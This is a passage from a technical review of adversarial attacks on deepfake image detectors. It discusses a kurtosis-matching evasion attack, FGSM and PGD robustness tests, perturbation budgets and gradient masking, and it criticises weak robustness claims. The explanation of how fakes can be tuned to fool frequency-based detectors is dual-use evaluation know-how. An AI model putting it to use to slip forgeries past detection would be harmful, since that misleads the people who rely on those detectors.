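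In a preliminary attack designed to get past the defence, Shahjahan and colleagues adjusted fakes until their kurtosis in each frequency band resembled that of real images. The improved spectrum detector lost about 30% of its recall, compared with 10% to 28% under the original attacks. The test is useful, but they say it needs further experiments. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (2023) had already shown that an attacker can bring the statistics of fakes closer to those of real images, and its attack fooled two frequency-based detectors.

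The main results are all for attacked images, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost on unaltered ones. The new D³ took longer to train than the other detectors. It needed about 14 hours per pass over the data on an Nvidia H100 processor, and more than two weeks in total, while the others took between one and just over four days on an older A100.

### Tests with large FGSM steps

Some detectors are considered robust mainly because of FGSM tests. *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (2021) combines the predictions of several networks and supports its claim of robustness with an FGSM test. *CAMME* (2025) presents a detector that combines visual, textual and frequency features, and tests it against FGSM and PGD. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, its F1 score was 96.1%, while the next best detector scored 66.6% and two others scored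 0%. This gap is evidence for combining different features only if the perturbations were computed separately on each detector. Perturbations computed on another model would mainly measure how well the attack transfers.

The test of DC-DAFDN, a deepfake detector from 2026, was even narrower. Its developers used FGSM with ε from 0.1 to 0.25 and reported an average gain of 3.36%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these values of ε are about 25 to 64 grey levels, or 5 to 12.5 times the 0.02 that Gandhi and Jain used. A change of 64 grey levels is obvious in a photograph of a face.

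FGSM at 0.25 does not try any of the small changes that a real attacker would prefer, even though the budget allows them, so a larger budget does not necessarily make the test harder. A detector could also do well because of gradient masking alone.

The DC-DAFDN result can show that the detector performs slightly better on average under one kind of strong, visible distortion. Testing it with random noise of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from a general tolerance of distortion. To support a claim of robustness against attackers, the developers would need to run PGD on the detector itself, with changes limited to a few grey levels per pixel, and also test transfer attacks from other detectors.
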